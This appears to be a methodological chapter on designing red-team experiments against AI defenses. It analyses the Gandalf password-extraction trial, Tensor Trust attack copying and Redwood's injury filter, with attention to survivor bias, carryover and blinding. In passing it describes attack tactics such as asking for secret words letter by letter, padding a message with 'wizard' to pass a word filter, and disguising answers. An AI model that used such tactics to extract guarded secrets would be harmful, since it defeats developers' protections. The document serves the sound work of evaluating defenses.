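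Pfister and colleagues also tested whether the three middle defenses block the same attacks. The trial could not show this because players sent each prompt to only one defense at a time. The researchers took the last prompt from each session on those levels, leaving out the summarizer role because blocks there were hard to recognize. After removing duplicates, they sent each prompt to the weak system prompt and all three middle defenses, then discarded any that the weak system prompt blocked. Of the remaining prompts, 87 percent were blocked by at least one defense, but only 14.5 percent were blocked by all three.

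This is evidence that the defenses catch different prompts and that combining them helps. But the way the team selected the prompts lowers the overlap in what they catch. The last prompt of a successful session had usually just gotten past one of the three defenses, so all three could block it only if that defense responded differently the second time. The team also discarded the prompts that the weak system prompt had blocked, which removed easy attacks that all three defenses would probably have caught.

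The 87 percent is also not an estimate of how many attackers a combined defense would stop, because players wrote these prompts against one defense at a time and could not adapt them to all three. An unblocked answer may not reveal the password.

The replay does help with choosing how to combine filters. Blocking every prompt flagged by any of the three defenses would refuse 38 percent of the borderline requests. With security and users weighted equally, this rule has a developer utility of 0.75. The team tried every rule for combining the three verdicts, and the best scored 0.79.

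### Unequal effort in building the defenses

Pfister and colleagues warn against using their results to rank system prompts, word filters and model-based checkers in general, because they did not optimize the defenses equally. They put more work into the strong system prompt than into the model-based checker. The checker also used the same model as the chatbot, which they think left both open to the same attacks. A better checker might have beaten the strong prompt. Random assignment can't correct for this because it only balances the attackers facing each defense.

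When the arms are versions of the same filter, the organizers can give each version the same number of training runs, as Redwood did. Rival products are harder to equalize, particularly when one of the competitors runs the test. The organizers could give each developer the same sample of legitimate traffic, the same limit on false refusals and the same amount of time to tune its own product before the attackers start.

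## Assigning attackers to defenses, and the Gandalf trial

In a between-subjects design, researchers randomly assign each attacker to one arm. In a within-subject design, or crossover, each attacker works on several arms in random order. The Gandalf trial combined the two designs. Each player kept the same model and chatbot role throughout but faced the three middle defenses one after another.

### One arm per attacker or several

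Take an outcome such as the minutes an attacker needs for a first break, and let σ² be its variance across attackers, the same in both arms. If n attackers split evenly between two arms, each arm's average comes from n/2 people and has a variance of σ²/(n/2), or 2σ²/n. The arms contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add up:

between-subjects variance = 2σ²/n + 2σ²/n = 4σ²/n

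If all n attackers work on both arms, the researchers can subtract one of each person's results from the other and average the differences. When the two results have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ². Averaging over n people divides this by n:

within-subject variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results from the same attacker are. An expert tends to be fast on both arms and a beginner slow on both, and subtracting one result from the other removes what they share.

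Setting the two variances equal gives the number of people each design needs for the same precision. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, takes the result from a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney:

n (within) = n (between) × (1 − ρ)/2

With ρ = 0.6, 20 attackers who work in both arms give as precise an estimate as 100 who each work in only one. The 20 attackers complete 40 sessions, compared with 100 in the between-subject design, so researchers who pay by the hour save 60 percent, although they recruit 80 percent fewer people. Even with no correlation, the within-subject design needs only half as many people, because everyone supplies two results.

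A correlation of 0.6 is not always possible when the outcome is yes or no. In the example with Rosa, Tom, Wei and Ines, 75 percent would break the undefended model and 25 percent the defended one, so at least half of the attackers must get different results on the two arms, and ρ cannot exceed 1/3. The within-subject design then needs a third as many people instead of a fifth. The better the defense works, the lower this limit is. With break rates of 90 and 10 percent, ρ is at most 0.11, and the within-subject design needs 44 percent as many people. Measuring the time to a break avoids this limit.

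Lakens advises weighing the savings from reusing attackers across arms against order effects and carryover. Carryover is a serious worry here because an attacker who finds a trick on one arm will try it on the next. Researchers can avoid that risk and keep some of the savings by pairing attackers of similar ability and randomly assigning one from each pair to each arm. If results within a pair have correlation r, the variance of the estimated difference between arms is 4σ²(1 − r)/n, where σ² is the variance of individual results and n is the total number of attackers. With r = 0.4, the study needs 40 percent fewer people than an unpaired one for the same precision. Researchers could rank attackers for pairing with a short warm-up task that is identical for everyone.

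### When attackers share their tricks

Everything so far assumes that an attacker's result depends on that person's own arm and not on anyone else's. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption "interference". *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) makes the same assumption, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption.

The four attackers show what happens when it fails. Only Tom can beat the defended model by himself. Suppose that when he does, he tells whoever else is attacking it. If the draw sends Tom and Wei to the defended model together, Wei now succeeds. If Tom gets the undefended model, he breaks it with a simpler trick and never looks for the better one, so Wei fails on the defended model. Wei's result there depends on where Tom went, and the single 0 in Wei's row of the table can no longer describe it. Across the six possible splits,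 the defense now appears to lower the break rate by 100, 100, 50, 0, −50 and −50 percentage points, an average of 25 points instead of 50. Recruiting more people who share this way would not bring the average back up.

Attackers copy from each other when they can. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player writes instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account and tries to break into other players' accounts. Players see the full text and result of every attack on their own account. For each attack a player received, the researchers selected up to five others that were circulating at the same time among similar accounts but never reached that player.

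Within a week, players tried on somebody else 10.0 percent of the attacks that had beaten them, 0.7 percent of the attacks that had failed against them, and 0.03 percent of the attacks they had not received. Most of the copying happened within a day. Of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2 percent used a text that the attacker had received before first using it. Chen and colleagues describe these as associations, since nobody randomized which attacks each player received, but the gap between 10 percent and 0.03 percent is hard to explain without copying. This kind of copying harms an experiment because the attacks that spread are mostly the ones that work.

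Tensor Trust makes copying unusually easy. Gandalf players can't see each other's prompts in the game, but they can share them elsewhere. In July 2023, well before the randomized trial, Schneier (2023), in *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills*, told readers of a security blog about the game and invited them to post hints. One reader posted a prompt that asked for the forbidden words split into letters and reported that it worked on the first seven levels. Another complained that most of the posted prompts had stopped working, but later reported that one of the hints definitely worked on all seven. A third read the whole thread and finished the last level by combining strategies from it.

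Players in the trial could also have simply passed on the password, because everyone on a given level was apparently looking for the same word. Lakera's public data has 18 passwords for 18 combinations of level and role, and the sample records for the assistant's opening level all have the same one. Password sharing might explain one odd result. Against GPT-4o-mini in the summarizer role, players who beat the combined defense needed an average of 2 prompts, while those who beat the strong system prompt alone needed about 47. But very few players got that far, and luck or a repeated attempt could also explain the difference.

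Researchers can reduce interference by giving every attacker a different secret and asking participants not to discuss the task until the study ends. If participants will talk anyway, as colleagues do, researchers can assign each team to a single arm so that the talk stays within that arm. Precision then depends on the number of teams. If teammates share everything, 60 people in 12 teams provide little more information than 12 people working alone.

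### How players entered the Gandalf trial

The trial collected 279,675 prompts, about 18 per player, and 59,535 password guesses. Pfister and colleagues give the number of players as 15,448 in one place and 15,402 in another. They identified players by an anonymous session ID, so a person who returned on another device probably counted as a new player and got a new random assignment.

Lakera's team introduced the trial gradually on the game's public website, showing it by default to 1 percent of visitors, then 10 percent, and finally everyone. Until then, the other visitors got the classic game. The rollout does not bias the comparison between arms, because visitors were randomly assigned to an arm after they entered the trial. Players could switch to the classic game at any time, and even when every visitor saw the trial first, only about 30 percent of prompts went to its levels.

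An attacker's chances of being assigned each model and role varied during the trial. On October 23, the team looked at which combinations had the least data and adjusted the chances.

| Assignment | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 37.5% |
| General assistant | 33% | 18% |
| Text summarizer | 33% | 45% |
| Wizards only | 33% | 36% |

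When two arms have n₁ and n₂ attackers, the variance of the difference between them is σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂. Under the old weights, a comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 using n players had a variance of 11.7σ²/n, because so few of them got GPT-4. The new weights reduced this to 6.7σ²/n.

Because of the change, the models no longer had the same mix of early and late players. If half of the players came before the change, about 71 percent of the GPT-3.5 players would be early ones, compared with 21 percent of the GPT-4 players. If early players beat some level 50 percent of the time and later ones 30 percent, whichever model they faced, the overall success rate would be 44 percent against GPT-3.5 and 34 percent against GPT-4. That 10-point difference would come entirely from when the players arrived. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the models within each period and then averaging the results,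 but the published rates appear to pool the two periods.

Pfister and colleagues report that the order of the three middle defenses was uniformly random throughout. Early and late players with the same model and role were therefore equally likely to start with any of the three, so the change in weights does not distort comparisons between those defenses among such players.

Until October 21, a bug left a wrong password, OCTOPODES, alongside the real one in the strong system prompt for the general assistant. Pfister and colleagues did not investigate how this changed the difficulty but believe it had no significant impact. A player who extracted the wrong word and saw the game reject it might well have given up, which would make the strong prompt look better than it was. Randomizing the order of the defenses cannot correct for this, because the bug affected only one of the three. It also affected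 the models unequally, since GPT-3.5 players were more likely than GPT-4 players to have arrived before the fix.

### Comparing the three roles

Random assignment protects a comparison best when the comparison includes everyone who was assigned, even people who failed early or left. Pfister and colleagues do this when they compare the average number of levels, out of six, that players solved.

| Role | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
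|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Text summarizer | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| Wizards only | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |

Players solved the most levels against the general assistant, whichever model they faced. Pfister and colleagues consider this encouraging evidence that restricting an application to a narrow task makes it more secure. Much of the difference came from the weak system prompt, which 62 percent of players beat in the general role, 38 percent in the wizard role and 26 percent in the summarizer role.

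Players did not choose their role, so differences in skill are an unlikely explanation, although the change in assignment weights gave the general assistant a larger share of early players. But the roles differed in more than how narrow the task was. At the weak-prompt level, the general assistant had a one-sentence rule against telling anyone the password, while the summarizer had three worked examples and no such rule. One of the examples showed it summarizing a request for the password without answering it.

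The word filters differed even more. The assistant's filter blocked messages containing "password" or "secret", the summarizer's blocked messages containing "summarize", and the wizard chatbot's blocked messages without "wizard", which a player could get around by adding the word. The table therefore compares three combinations of task, instructions and filters, and narrowing the task alone might produce a smaller or larger gain.

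### Failure rates and the players who survive

The attacker failure rate (AFR) is harder to compare across levels, because it covers only the players who started a given level. These are the rates for the general assistant:

| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Weak system prompt | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Word filter | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
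| Second model call (checker) | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Strong system prompt | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| All three combined | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

With GPT-3.5, 21 percent of players failed against the weak system prompt, but only 15 percent failed when the game added a checker to it. The checker could hardly have helped the attackers, since it only blocks some of the answers that the chatbot would otherwise have given.

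The explanation is survivor bias, since different people played the two levels. The 21 percent who failed against the weak prompt never reached the checker, while the remaining players had just beaten the same prompt and had also had more practice.

A rough correction is possible. Assume that the players who failed against the weak prompt would also have failed against the weak prompt with a checker, and that everyone who beat the weak prompt would have done as well as those who went on. Then the failure rate with the checker, for the whole group that tried the weak prompt, is

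0.21 + 0.79 × 0.15 = 0.33

So the checker raised the failure rate from 0.21 to about 0.33. The same calculation gives increases from 0.38 to 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.20 to 0.51 for GPT-4. These figures are probably still too low, because the players who met the checker had practiced on the earlier levels.

The last row has the same problem in a more extreme form. With GPT-4, the strong system prompt alone had a failure rate of 0.93, but the combined defense, which included that same prompt, had a rate of 0.78. Only players who had beaten all three middle defenses reached the combined defense. Across the three roles and three models, 8 of the 27 failure rates for middle defenses are lower than the rate for the weak prompt with the same role and model. The largest drop is for GPT-4o-mini in the wizard role, from 0.73 with the weak prompt to 0.41 with the word filter added.

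Survivor bias also affects comparisons between models. The weak prompt stopped 38 percent of the GPT-4o-mini players who tried it and about 20 percent of those facing other models. The players who reached GPT-4o-mini's middle defenses were therefore probably stronger on average. This is why Pfister and colleagues measure only what each middle defense adds to the weak prompt. Comparing models at the opening level is safer because nobody had yet dropped out between levels, and the models hardly differ there.

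Two other published figures do not fit the table. Pfister and colleagues write that 24.4 percent of players in the general role passed all three middle defenses. But with every model, at most 18 percent of those who tried the strong prompt beat it, so the share who passed all three must be far lower. The 24.4 percent may be the share who beat at least one. The paper also reports that 2.9 percent of those who played the combined level beat it, whereas the table implies 19 percent with GPT-3.5 and 22 percent with GPT-4. The 2.9 percent seems to come from dividing 0.7 percent, the share of players who beat the combined level, by the same 24.4 percent. If so, the denominator includes many people who never reached that level, and the published figure makes the combined defense look stronger than the trial showed.

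### What it means when a player leaves

The failure rate combines people who tried hard and failed, people who got bored, and people who went back to the classic game.

Boredom matters more on harder levels because they take longer. With GPT-3.5, players who succeeded needed an average of 4 prompts against the checker and 28 against the strong system prompt. If players had a 2 percent chance of leaving after each prompt, about 8 percent would have left after 4 prompts and 43 percent after 28. Many of the players who failed against the strong prompt might therefore have succeeded if they had kept going.

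The failure rate is still useful for judging a defense against casual attackers, since wearing them out does keep them from getting in, but it is less informative about determined ones. Randomizing the order cannot separate patience from skill, because the defense itself determines how much patience a player needs. A study that pays people to keep working for a fixed period comes closer to measuring how a determined attacker would do.

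### Comparing only the first middle defense

The trial's best comparison between defenses is among the three middle ones. Everyone who reached them had beaten the weak prompt with the same model and role, and which defense they faced first was random. Pfister and colleagues treat all sessions on these levels as directly comparable, but players reached their second middle defense only by beating the first, so survivor bias returns from the second one on.

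It can create a difference between defenses that are equally strong. In an invented example, 600 players are split into groups of 100, one for each of the six possible orders. Half of the players know how to make the chatbot disguise its answer, which always beats both the word filter and the checker. Half of those who know this method, and half of those who don't, are good at persuasion, which always beats the strong prompt. Nobody has any other method, learns anything new or quits early. Half of the players who have just beaten the weak prompt would therefore fail against any given one of the three other defenses. The table gives the number of sessions, with failures in parentheses.

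| Place in the order | Word filter | Checker | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 (100) | 200 (100) | 200 (100) |
| Second | 100 (25) | 100 (25) | 100 (50) |
| Third | 50 (0) | 50 (0) | 100 (50) |
| All sessions | 350 (125) | 350 (125) | 400 (200) |
| AFR, all sessions | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The strong prompt appears to be the best defense by 14 percentage points. This happens because everyone who faced the word filter after the checker had already used the trick that beats both, while no earlier level selected people who could beat the strong prompt. The correct failure rate is 0.50 for all three, as the first row shows.

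Analyzing only the first middle defense each player faced turns this part of the trial into an ordinary between-subjects experiment. The players facing the three defenses then differ only by chance, and all of them have practiced on the same two levels. This recommendation is an inference from the design; Pfister and colleagues don't propose or test it. Theory supports it for simpler experiments in which everyone meets two conditions. Liu and Zhang prove that the first round of such an experiment is a valid between-subjects experiment by itself. Averaging both rounds adds an error equal to half the difference in carryover between the two orders. The case for using only the first round is stronger in Gandalf because players also dropped out in later rounds.

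Comparing only first defenses reduces the sample. In the invented example, the analyst would discard 500 of 1,100 sessions. Liu and Zhang find that using both rounds usually gives a more precise estimate when people behave similarly in each, so the discarded sessions would be worth keeping if carryover and dropout were harmless. Gandalf had thousands of players, though, so some loss of precision would be acceptable. The comparison would still apply only to players good enough to beat the weak prompt, and it would not remove the effects of the wrong password, early quitting or shared answers.

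The gap between the strong prompt and the other two defenses is probably too large for survivor bias alone to explain. With GPT-4, the failure rates were 0.93 for the strong prompt, 0.43 for the word filter and 0.39 for the checker. The order of the last two is much less certain, since selection can produce a difference well over 4 percentage points, as the invented example shows.

Anyone can check this, because Lakera published each player's order of levels along with the model, role and time of every prompt. An analyst could keep only each player's first middle defense and drop the sessions from before the password fix. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis. The first step would be to test whether the shuffle was fair. In ten sample records from early October 2024, all nine players had the same two middle levels in the same relative order. With a fair shuffle,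 nine players would agree on any such pair only about 1 percent of the time. Nine players are too few to show that something went wrong, but the full data would settle the question.

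## Learning and order effects, and the Redwood rotation study

Attackers who work on several defenses in turn get quicker at the task, tire, and remember what worked. Researchers who compare the same person's results on two defenses have to separate these changes from the effect of the defenses.

### Practice, fatigue and carryover

Practice is the general improvement that comes from doing the task. An attacker learns how the interface works and what counts as a break, whichever defense comes first. Fatigue has the opposite effect, as people run out of ideas or patience after hours of refusals. Carryover is more specific than either, and occurs when what someone learned on one arm changes their performance on a later one. An attacker who discovers that one filter misses injuries that a story only implies will soon try implied injuries on the next filter. How much time this saves depends on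 whether the next filter has the same weakness.

Practice effects can be large even within a few minutes. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged warnings from a security scanner, using two versions of an explanation tool in turn. Within each 15-minute block, the median time per warning fell from 5.1 minutes for the first to 3.7, 2.5 and 1.2 for the next three. The later figures exaggerate the learning, because slow participants ran out of time before they reached a third or fourth warning, but the median fell by more than a quarter between the first warning and the second. If attackers improved that much between attacking an undefended model and then a defended one, a defense that made attacks take 38 percent longer would appear to have no effect.

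Medical researchers handle carryover with a washout period, in which they wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, note that this often can't work in software experiments, because participants would have to unlearn a technique. An attacker who has found a jailbreak would likewise have to unlearn it. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments, all from papers that cite a set of guidelines for analyzing such designs. About 36 percent of the experiments dealt properly with practice and fatigue, but only about 3 percent included carryover in their statistical model.

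### Counterbalancing and Latin squares

Counterbalancing means varying the order of the arms so that each arm appears equally often in each position. With two arms, half the attackers start with one and half with the other. With four arms there are 24 possible orders, but four are enough if researchers arrange them in a Latin square, a grid in which every arm appears once in each row and each column.

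| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, each arm also comes directly after every other arm exactly once. In a simpler square that only shifts the order by one place for each group (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), B comes directly after A in three groups and never directly after C or D, so anything people learn on A shows up mainly in the results for B.

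Every arm gets the same share of early and late days, so the effect of practice cancels, but it cancels exactly only if the arms are compared on the right scale. Suppose that a new attacker takes 20 minutes to break a weak defense and 40 to break a strong one, and that half of the attackers start with each. If practice takes 5 minutes off the time for the second defense, the averages are 17.5 and 37.5 minutes. The difference is still 20 minutes, but the ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.14. If practice instead takes 20 percent off that time, the averages are 18 and 36 minutes, so the ratio is still 2.0 but the difference shrinks to 18 minutes. A percentage cut is more plausible for attack times, since an attacker can't save 5 minutes on a defense that takes 4 minutes to break. That is a reason to report the ratio of the times instead of the difference.

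### When learning carries over in one direction

Suppose the same two defenses are tested with no general practice or fatigue effects, but attackers who start with the strong defense learn tricks that halve their later time on the weak one. Starting with the weak defense gives no such help against the strong one.

| | Weak defense | Strong defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who start with the weak one | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.0 |
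| Attackers who start with the strong one | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 4.0 |
| Average of both orders | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.7 |
| First sessions only | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.0 |

Although the orders are perfectly balanced, the strong defense appears to last 2.7 times as long as the weak one, instead of the true 2.0 times. Earlier learning helps the red-teamers in half of the sessions on the weak defense but in none on the strong defense, so its effect doesn't cancel out in the comparison. The estimated difference between the defenses is 25 minutes instead of 20. The 5-minute error is half the difference between the two carryover effects (10 minutes and zero), as Liu and Zhang's result predicts.

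The four-arm square has the same problem. Groups 3 and 4 attack D before A. If D is the strong defense and A the weak one, and those groups break A in 10 minutes while the others take 20, the average time to break A is again 15 minutes.

First-session data measure how long each defense lasts against newcomers, because nobody has yet learned anything from another arm. Against attackers with experience of stronger systems, the weak defense lasts only 10 minutes. The 15-minute average describes an arbitrary mixture of newcomers and experienced attackers. A developer who cares about experienced attackers could train every attacker on the same strong system beforehand, then randomly assign each to one arm.

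Using only first sessions has a drawback, as an earlier study by Johnson and colleagues illustrates. Twenty people judged whether security warnings were real, using a prototype of the explanation tool and a commercial product called Qodana. The ten who started with the prototype judged 52 percent of warnings correctly with it, then 56 percent with Qodana. The ten who started with Qodana judged 24 percent correctly with it, then 30 percent with the prototype. Averaged over both orders, accuracy was 41 percent with the prototype and 40 percent with Qodana, but in first sessions alone the prototype led by 28 percentage points.

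Carryover could explain this pattern. The prototype may have taught people how to judge warnings, and they may have kept that skill after switching. If so, the first sessions give the better estimate. But the ten people who started with the prototype may have been more skilled to begin with, in which case the average over both orders is better. With only ten people in each group, the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Johnson and colleagues concluded that order had mattered more than the tools, but did not resolve why.

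Researchers can test for unequal carryover by adding up each person's two results and comparing the totals between orders. In the worked example, attackers who start with the weak defense need 60 minutes in total, and those who start with the strong one need 50. The 10-minute gap is the difference in carryover, and half of it is the bias.

This test compares different people, so it loses the crossover's precision. The estimated carryover bias has a variance of 2σ²(1 + ρ)/n, compared with 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for the estimated defense effect. With ρ = 0.6, the first variance is four times the second. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a given defense effect would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a carryover bias of the same size. Finding no significant carryover is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Researchers who expect tricks to transfer should choose the first-session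 comparison as their main result before they see any data, and recruit enough people for it.

### Crossover experiments on obfuscated software

Software engineers ran controlled attack experiments with crossover designs well before anyone did so with language models. They studied obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder for people to understand. Game companies, for example, use it against cheating.

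*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five such experiments with 74 students. The students attacked a car-racing game and a chat program. One task was to change the game so that the car never lost fuel. Some versions used identifier renaming, which replaces meaningful names in the code with random ones. Others used opaque predicates, which add branches that the program never follows.

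Each student worked in two sessions of up to two hours, with a different program and a different version of the protection in each. Four groups covered the possible orders. Everyone practiced beforehand on a third, unprotected program, so some of the steepest learning happened before the first session. Students took a break between the sessions to limit fatigue, and supervisors prevented them from working together.

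Renaming was more effective than opaque predicates. In the experiment with 22 doctoral students, participants completed 87 percent of the change tasks on clear code, averaging 4.5 minutes per successful change, and 60 percent on renamed code, averaging 9.9 minutes. In a separate experiment, opaque predicates lengthened successful changes from 5.6 to 8.6 minutes but had no significant effect on how many students succeeded.

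Ceccato and colleagues also tested whether results differed between the two sessions. On tasks that required understanding the code, students were much more efficient in the second session if the code was clear, but hardly more efficient if it was obfuscated. They concluded that obfuscation limits how much attackers can reuse what they have learned. If so, the average over both sessions overstates how much obfuscation hinders newcomers, because it includes the practiced students' better results on clear code.

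Another possible explanation is that attacking the harder version was better training. In the experiments that included clear code, everyone who attacked it second had attacked obfuscated code first. A crossover with two arms and two sessions can't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce the same four averages. The difference in learning was only marginally significant, and it did not appear on the tasks that required changing the program.

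A later experiment included order in its statistical model. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017) recruited 15 students to attack two lottery programs, but dropped one student from the analysis because of implausible times. The protection merged several variables into one so that attackers could no longer read their values directly. As in the earlier experiments, each student switched programs and conditions in the second session. The protection cut the rate of successful attacks about sixfold on both programs.

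Viticchié and colleagues found no significant effect of order, but they estimated that the second task took 9.5 minutes less than the first. That is longer than the 6.5 minutes students needed on average for the easiest task. With 14 people, a real effect of that size could go undetected. Their model also used a single order term for clear and protected code, so it could not detect the unequal learning that Ceccato and colleagues reported. Still, unequal learning would have to be very strong to explain much of a sixfold difference.

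Changing the program between sessions prevents attackers from reusing a specific answer. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this when it asked 50 undergraduates to predict the output of short programs. Each student saw several levels of obfuscation but never the same program at two levels. The equivalent for an AI defense is a new password or a new forbidden question in each arm. Attackers can still reuse methods, such as asking for an answer in code or spreading a request over several messages, and a method is often the most valuable thing an attacker learns.

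### How Redwood rotated its attackers

Redwood used a longer rotation to compare its four filters. Ziegler and colleagues put the filters in a random order for each contractor and assigned the next filter in that order each day. They collected 14 days of data so that every contractor would work on every filter for at least three days.

Repeating the order reduces the bias from practice. Suppose a contractor went through the same order of four filters three times in 12 days, spending one day at a time on each. The first filter would fall on days 1, 5 and 9, and the last on days 4, 8 and 12, so their average positions would be day 5 and day 8. If the contractor had instead spent three days in a row on each filter, the averages would be day 2 and day 11. Random orders balance the remaining gap only on average, whereas a Latin square would have balanced it exactly. The difference matters most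 when there are few attackers, and Ziegler and colleagues do not say how many took part.

Contractors started each attack from a new passage, so they could not resubmit an old success. The team disguised the threshold so it looked the same for every filter. Contractors had to clock in before working. The clock stopped when they clocked out, closed the page or did nothing for five minutes.

A passage that fooled the filter counted as a break only if it was also judged to describe an injury. Two other contractors made that judgment, and a third settled disagreements. This check mattered because an attacker who struggles against a strong filter is tempted to submit something vague. The judgment was difficult even for the labelers, two of whom disagreed on about 10 percent of adversarial passages, compared with 0.4 percent of ordinary ones. They judged that 84 percent of the 1,584 passages in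 the final set described an injury. That makes about 1,330 breaks, or roughly 290 to 580 hours of attacking at the published speeds.

For each filter, the team divided the total working time by the number of successful passages. The time per successful passage rose with each kind of training added. The team also ran a smaller experiment in which contractors attacked the first and last filters without the editing tool and its suggested replacements.

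| | Baseline filter | Final filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2.0 |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5) |

The two ratios agree well, although the second is much less precise. Adversarial training therefore seems to have roughly doubled the time these contractors took to break the filter, whether or not they had help.

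### Why Redwood equalized time instead of attacks

Ziegler and colleagues chose equal working time over collecting the same number of attacks on each filter and comparing how long they took. With equal numbers of attacks, any contractors who were relatively better against one filter than another could have biased the comparison.

A quota of breaks per filter can make two equally strong filters look different if fast and slow contractors supply different shares of the breaks on each. In an invented example, a fast contractor needs 10 minutes per break on either filter, a slow one needs 30, and the team stops work on each filter after 40 breaks. If the fast contractor supplies 30 of the breaks on the first filter but only 10 on the second, the average times are 15 and 25 minutes, and the second filter looks much stronger. If each contractor instead spends ten hours on each filter, they produce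 80 breaks per filter in 20 hours of work, or one every 15 minutes.

Equal time fixes this only if each person divides their hours evenly between the filters. Redwood assigned whole days, and contractors could work longer on some days than on others, so the balance was approximate. Dividing total time by total breaks also gives fast contractors more influence on the result. In the example, it yields 15 minutes, although the two people average 10 and 30 minutes, with a mean of 20. This makes both filters look quicker to break than they would be for a typical contractor, but it does not favor either one.

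Assigning one filter for a whole day was also meant to give contractors a chance to learn tricks specific to it, which is closer to how a determined attacker would study a single system. But it gives them more time to find tricks they can use on a different filter the next day.

### One-way transfer between the filters

Ziegler and colleagues took the passages written to attack each filter and ran them through the other three. The final filter blocked most attacks aimed at earlier versions, but attacks aimed at the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The team saw this as a sign that the final filter's remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove, rather than new ones it had introduced.

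This makes unequal carryover plausible, although the paper doesn't examine it. A contractor who found a trick against the final filter on Monday could use it against the baseline on Tuesday, but a trick found against the baseline would often fail on the final filter. The team later reported that many contractors found simple tactics and kept using them. Unequal carryover would shorten the baseline times, as in the worked example, and make the benefit of training look larger than it would be for newcomers.

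The bias may still be small. Learning a sophisticated trick saves no time on the baseline if a simpler one already works there just as quickly. The transfer test also used finished passages, so it shows that the filters shared weaknesses, but not that contractors remembered and exploited them. Carryover is also very unlikely to explain the whole difference, because attacks can transfer in just one direction only if the final filter blocks some that the baseline lets through. Carryover therefore casts more doubt on the exact figure of 2.0 than on which filter was stronger.

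Comparing results from each contractor's first day would help check for learning and order effects, but Ziegler and colleagues report only times pooled over the whole study. Even first-day results might not show how newcomers perform, because Redwood had already paid contractors to write thousands of attacks for training the filters. If some of the same people took part in the evaluation, they were already well practiced. The final filter had also been trained on their own attacks, which would have made it harder for them to beat than for someone with a different style.

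### The editing tool and the team's later assessment

Before anyone had timed contractors without the editing tool, a member of the team guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times faster. The measured speedup was 1.5 times on the baseline (20 minutes without the tool and 13 with it) and 1.7 times on the final filter (44 minutes without and 26 with). Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the tool, which may help explain why its benefit seemed so large.

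Order could have affected this comparison too. The team published the 13- and 26-minute times before it announced the smaller experiment, so those figures probably come from the main rotation. Contractors who later attacked without the tool would have had more practice, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. But even if practice had cut their times by a quarter, the corrected speedup would be only 2.1 to 2.3 times.

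The team suggested that the tool helps more with blatant injuries than with the ambiguous ones contractors usually submitted. One researcher used it to get an obvious description of a death past the final filter in about 40 minutes. Nobody timed comparable attacks without the tool, so the larger speedup on such attacks is untested.

A few months after publishing the results, the team said its original tone had been too positive. It had hoped to build a filter that never let an injury through, but the final version still missed some blatant ones. Adversarial training also had not measurably reduced failures on ordinary, randomly generated text. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks rather than getting better at recognizing injuries in general.

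A follow-up test supports this suspicion. For more than 99 percent of a held-out set of tool-made attacks, the final filter put the chance that the passage described an injury below 50 percent, although most such passages did describe one. Training had apparently raised the scores of many attacks just past the blocking threshold of about 0.2 percent. This was enough to double the contractors' working time, but it suggests that the filter still had little ability to identify what was wrong with the passages.

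The attacks written without the tool are some evidence that the filter learned more than how to spot the tool's suggested words, because contractors writing by hand took 2.2 times as long to break the final version as the baseline. However, the final filter had also trained on handwritten attacks, so it may have learned to spot the contractors' habits as well as the tool's suggestions. To address this, the team proposed retraining the filter after every small batch of attacks, which would have forced contractors to look for new tactics.

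## Blinding attackers, judges and analysts

Random assignment makes the groups of attackers alike at the start, but attackers may behave differently if they learn which arm they are in. An attacker who expects an unbeatable filter may give up early, which makes the defense look stronger, or may skip simple requests and go straight to elaborate disguises. A judge who knows that an answer came from the defended model may be more likely to call it harmless. An analyst who knows which arm is which may unintentionally exclude data that count against the defense. Researchers guard against these biases with blinding, which keeps attackers, judges and analysts from knowing which arm a result comes from.

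### Hiding the arm from attackers

Ziegler and colleagues did not tell Redwood's contractors which filter they were attacking. The filters had slightly different thresholds, which could have revealed which one was in use, so the team rescaled the scores to make every threshold appear to be 5 percent, as it had been when contractors wrote attacks for training.

Contractors could still notice that some filters were harder to beat than others. No study can hide how hard a defense is to break, because attackers find that out by attacking it.

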